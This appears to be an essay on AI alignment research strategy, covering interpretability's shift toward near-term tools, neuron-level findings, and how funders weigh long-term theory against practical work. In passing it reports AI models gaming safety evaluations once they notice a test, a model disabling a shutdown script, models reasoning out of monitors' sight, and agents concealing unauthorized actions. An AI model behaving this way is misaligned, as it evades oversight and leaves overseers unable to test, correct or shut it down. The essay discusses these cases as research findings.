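Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It has since given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why.

The researchers' main complaint is about how they measured progress. They succeeded in reproducing a model's activity more accurately with fewer dictionary entries, but they could infer little from the smaller error about what the tool could do. Eliminating the error would have been wonderful but was never realistic, and nobody knew how small it had to be before they could rely on the dictionary.

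Nanda and colleagues learned more when they tested the dictionaries on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from dictionary entries would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The dictionaries also did poorly at making a model unlearn things. They were better for finding things nobody had known to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has facts about. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the technique was useful, but not useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into it.

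The example that impressed them most came from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity that went with this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate to about 8%. The team had repaired the safety test without understanding most of the model, using a simple method that sparse autoencoders did not beat.

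Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, although its behavior looked like self-protection. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

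The team now begins with what it calls a North Star, a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well. It then picks a proxy task, a test on today's models that would show real progress towards that goal, and first tries the methods that take the least effort. In exploratory work, researchers can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, and the team aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is promising. It advises against extending the period more than once without a proxy task.

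Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that this discipline has its own danger. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly designed test and miss every strategic lie. Proxy tasks also favour questions that researchers can study using today's models. The team accepts this because it expects the first dangerous AI systems to resemble current language models if they arrive soon.

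They agree that some part of the field should pursue basic research but disagree about how much, and they allow longer trial periods for slow work such as designing new architectures. Their claim is about what an additional researcher should work on. They expect open-ended science to get more people than it should, because many researchers find it the most attractive kind of work.

The evidence against sparse autoencoders seems good, but it is weaker evidence against the original goal, because a flawed approach can fail on a problem that isn't especially hard, as in Wu's model. Nanda's conclusion goes further than the evidence on that one tool. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

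### Anthropic's 18-month horizon

Anthropic kept the larger ambition for longer. In a 2025 essay, its chief executive, Amodei, hoped that researchers could succeed at interpretability before AI models reached "an overwhelming level of power". He set the company a target of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the interpretability team had moved much of its effort over the past year to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but most of the reasons he gives concern a growing need for help with current models.

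One need is for monitoring, because developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, and that works only while the model does its important thinking in writing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, developers will need tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

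The other need is to investigate incidents. AI agents have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey regards as a natural question for his team.

Anthropic also had a tool that was already useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. The reconstruction fails unless the description carries information about the activity. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. AI agents were also better at investigating a deliberately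 misaligned model with the tool than without it.

But nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being faithful. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the describing model can invent the thoughts developers are trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which words. More broadly, it argues that work that only increases understanding disappears once researchers have to beat simple methods on a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, which answers part of the first objection. Lindsey also accepts that tools of this kind aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

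The choice of 18 months makes sense on a short forecast. If the deadline is equally likely to arrive in any given month, and has an even chance of arriving within two years, a six-month project keeps 84% of its expected value, an 18-month project keeps 59%, and a five-year project keeps 18%. The team still does basic science, including work on model cognition and on how training generalises, meaning how lessons from training affect behaviour in new situations. But it has mostly stopped waiting for a full description of the model before trying to use what it knows.

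### An obstacle that may have been smaller than it looked

A few weeks before Lindsey's update, Cammarata, who had helped establish the case for superposition, argued that the field had misread its evidence. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports on many months of studying individual neurons at Goodfire, an interpretability company. If he is right, the goal that DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from may be closer than either assumed.

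Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model that much of the early work relied on, were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames ordinary faults in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. He finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer make sense when the model is given later design improvements, with its size and training data unchanged. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main function, often with minor related ones, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

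On this account, many seemingly unrelated functions of a neuron result from how it developed during training. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original sequence. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its functions were an arbitrary mixture.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. The figures from 2023 and 2026 also come from different models and methods, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% overstates the progress. testingthewaters found the work interesting but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. Naming every neuron in a network also wouldn't by itself show whether the network is honest.

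Even so, some people with money are interested. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research.

A funder can benefit from testing a hypothesis like this before funding research that depends on it. Suppose the hypothesis has a 20% chance of being right, and that it would raise a foundational programme's chance of an insight from 5% to 25%. The average chance is then 9%, and the foundational programme in the opening example needs a payoff 20 times that of the near-term one to be the better choice. A funder who thinks the ratio is about 15 would choose the near-term programme. If a cheap study confirmed the hypothesis, the required ratio would fall to about 7, and the same funder should switch to the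 foundational programme. Independent researchers could probably test a good sample of neurons within months, since many of the models are public.

### OpenAI's four-year target

In July 2023, OpenAI set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It formed a team called Superalignment to do this, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use many copies of it for the rest of the work.

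The team published useful research quickly. In December 2023, it reported training GPT-4 on the imperfect judgements of a much weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then often performed about as well as GPT-3.5, which was better than the weaker model but below GPT-4's full ability. Anthropic later had nine copies of Claude work on the same problem.

OpenAI disbanded the ten-month-old team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20%.

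The programme therefore ended before anyone could learn whether four years was enough. The box model omits this kind of failure, since it assumes that funders deliver the effort they promise. If a company has a 25% chance each year of cancelling a programme for reasons unrelated to its results, a four-year programme has a 32% chance of finishing, compared with 87% for a six-month project. In the opening example, that alone could cut a foundational programme's chance of success to a third.

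Urgent work can also delay a long programme inside a company, even if the company doesn't cancel it. Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" project, an attempt to find unconventional ways of securing its systems, from May to the end of September 2026. It moved the resources to a broad improvement in existing protections because it judged that the safety benefit would be greater. That may have been the right decision, but a company could make sound decisions like this one every few months and never finish such a project.

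### What two theory groups did

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on agent foundations and related mathematics. It began a new set of research directions in 2017 and reported at the end of 2020 that they had largely failed to meet its hopes. In January 2024, it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its agent foundations researchers left that year, and some continued the work elsewhere.

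MIRI still thinks a solution would be enormously valuable, but it has lowered its estimate of *s*, the chance of finding one in the time available, and concluded that its staff could do more to extend that time. Its experience is evidence that the problem is hard, since the institute had worked on it for longer than almost anyone. But MIRI was a small group with a distinctive approach, and a few dozen people would probably have failed to solve even a moderately hard problem.

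The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, continued with theory. It aims to explain a network's behaviour well enough to calculate how likely rare and dangerous outputs are, without waiting to see one. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. Developers who test it on a million random inputs have a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, but if the model handled a billion requests a day, it would fail about once a day.

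ARC's standard for this programme is that an estimate derived from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computing. The standard resembles one of DeepMind's proxy tasks, although the programme is foundational by any definition. A theorist can clearly fail to meet it, which is rare in this field and makes it easier for a funder to decide when to stop funding the work.

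This research still has far to go. In January 2026, ARC published a collection of tiny networks, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and invited others to explain them. ARC could not yet fully explain one with 432 parameters that had learned to find the second-largest of ten numbers. The largest language models have trillions of parameters. This difference in size doesn't show how much work remains, because small networks aren't always easier to understand and a general method could work at every size once somebody finds it. But it does suggest that a funder who expects transformative AI in 2027 shouldn't count on this method being ready.

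### The case for keeping theorists at work

One argument for foundational research is that near-term work already depends on it. Theorists first described many of the problems that engineers now study in real models, such as behaving well only when watched, years before any model could show them. Theoretical arguments have also shaped how governments and AI companies think about risk. This account of the past is fair, but it supports research that gives engineers new questions more than research that would be useful only if it produced a complete solution.

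Another argument for foundational work is that it could be useful after the first powerful systems are built. Suppose that present methods, together with laws and human oversight, keep roughly human-level AI under control for ten or twenty years. People would still need a way to align superintelligence, and theory that seems too slow now could be finished by then. This argument is weaker if timelines are short, since several forecasters expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI within a year or so, but it remains strong for anyone who considers a slow path or a long pause a serious possibility. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had decided to pause the general release of new advanced models. This would give theorists more time only if it also slowed the building of such models.

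The most practical argument for funding theory is that a mathematician who studies ideal reasoners may have no particular talent for running experiments on language models. If that person's alternative is a job outside AI safety, moving them out of theory gains nothing for near-term work. Their research also costs little, which lowers the required ratio in the opening table from 36 to 3.6. But theory can carry risks too. One theorist has avoided publishing several ideas for over a year because work on how an ideal agent would plan is uncomfortably close to advice on building better planners.

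Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a different objection in the discussion of DeepMind's change of course. He thinks that asking researchers how every project will help, and within how many years, steers them away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin couldn't have explained in advance what their theories would be good for. Ngo complains that much of the AI safety field no longer tries to do work that could solve alignment, and he fears that newcomers will give up on that aim before they understand it.

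Ngo's example of an attitude he dislikes comes from Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research. Shlegeris has written that he spends most of his time on relatively cheap measures that AI companies could adopt to reduce risk, and on how to get them to spend a little more. To Ngo this sounds like giving up. But it also shows clearly what can be lost when researchers choose foundational work. If companies will spend only a little on safety before the deadline, a researcher who can design safeguards they would use sets aside valuable work to develop a theory they might ignore.

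People who replied to Ngo denied that they had given up. One thought that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who believes such improvements can succeed should generally favour them. Another didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but still expected large reductions in risk. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that now worried everyone.

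The examples of Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for a funder, because equally curious people who found nothing have been forgotten, and neither man was working to a deadline. Ngo's argument is more convincing when applied to the field as a whole. If every funder and researcher chooses the project with the better odds this year, nobody will be working on the theory if there turns out to be time for it. Shlegeris's argument applies best to engineers who know how AI companies work, and least to mathematicians who have no taste for engineering. Ngo and Shlegeris could each be right about what they should work on themselves.

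### Who pays for long bets in 2026

The company teams have moved towards near-term work, while some of the largest outside funders have moved away from it. Coefficient Giving has committed $160 million to Resolution, four times the roughly $40 million it planned to spend on its whole 2025 call for technical safety research. Most of the 21 areas in that call involved experiments on existing kinds of model, such as looking for hidden behaviour or testing safeguards. But the call also included theoretical work on estimating rare misbehaviour, the problem ARC works on, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

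The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the main public example. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million, and by February 2026 it had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects across eight countries. That averages £450,000 a project, enough to pay a few researchers for a couple of years. The institute looks for people outside AI safety, including specialists in game theory, cryptography and the theory of computation. The practical argument for theory applies to many of them, since they would probably not have worked on near-term safeguards.

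The two funders have taken different kinds of risk. The Alignment Project spreads its money over many small projects, which limits the loss if one approach is flawed, but none of them is likely to be large enough for work that needs a big team or a lot of computing power. Coefficient Giving has put much more into one organisation, Resolution, which can move people from a failing line of work to a better one without waiting for a new grant. But the same people lead all of Resolution's projects, so the projects may suffer from the same mistakes.

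It makes sense for outside funders to pay for more of the theory. A researcher inside Anthropic or Google DeepMind can examine models that nobody else can see, and gives up time for that work by spending a year on pure mathematics. A complexity theorist at a university gives up much less. Outside funders can also promise several years of support without having to ship a product, though they can change their minds too.

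The disadvantage is that theory developed outside AI companies may be harder for them to use. If uptake falls from 30% to 15%, the payoff ratio in the opening example doubles to 72. OpenAI has put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners in it, which gives their staff some reason to follow the results. A funder could strengthen that link by paying a few researchers to spend part of each year inside an AI company, where they would find out early which of their assumptions about training are false.
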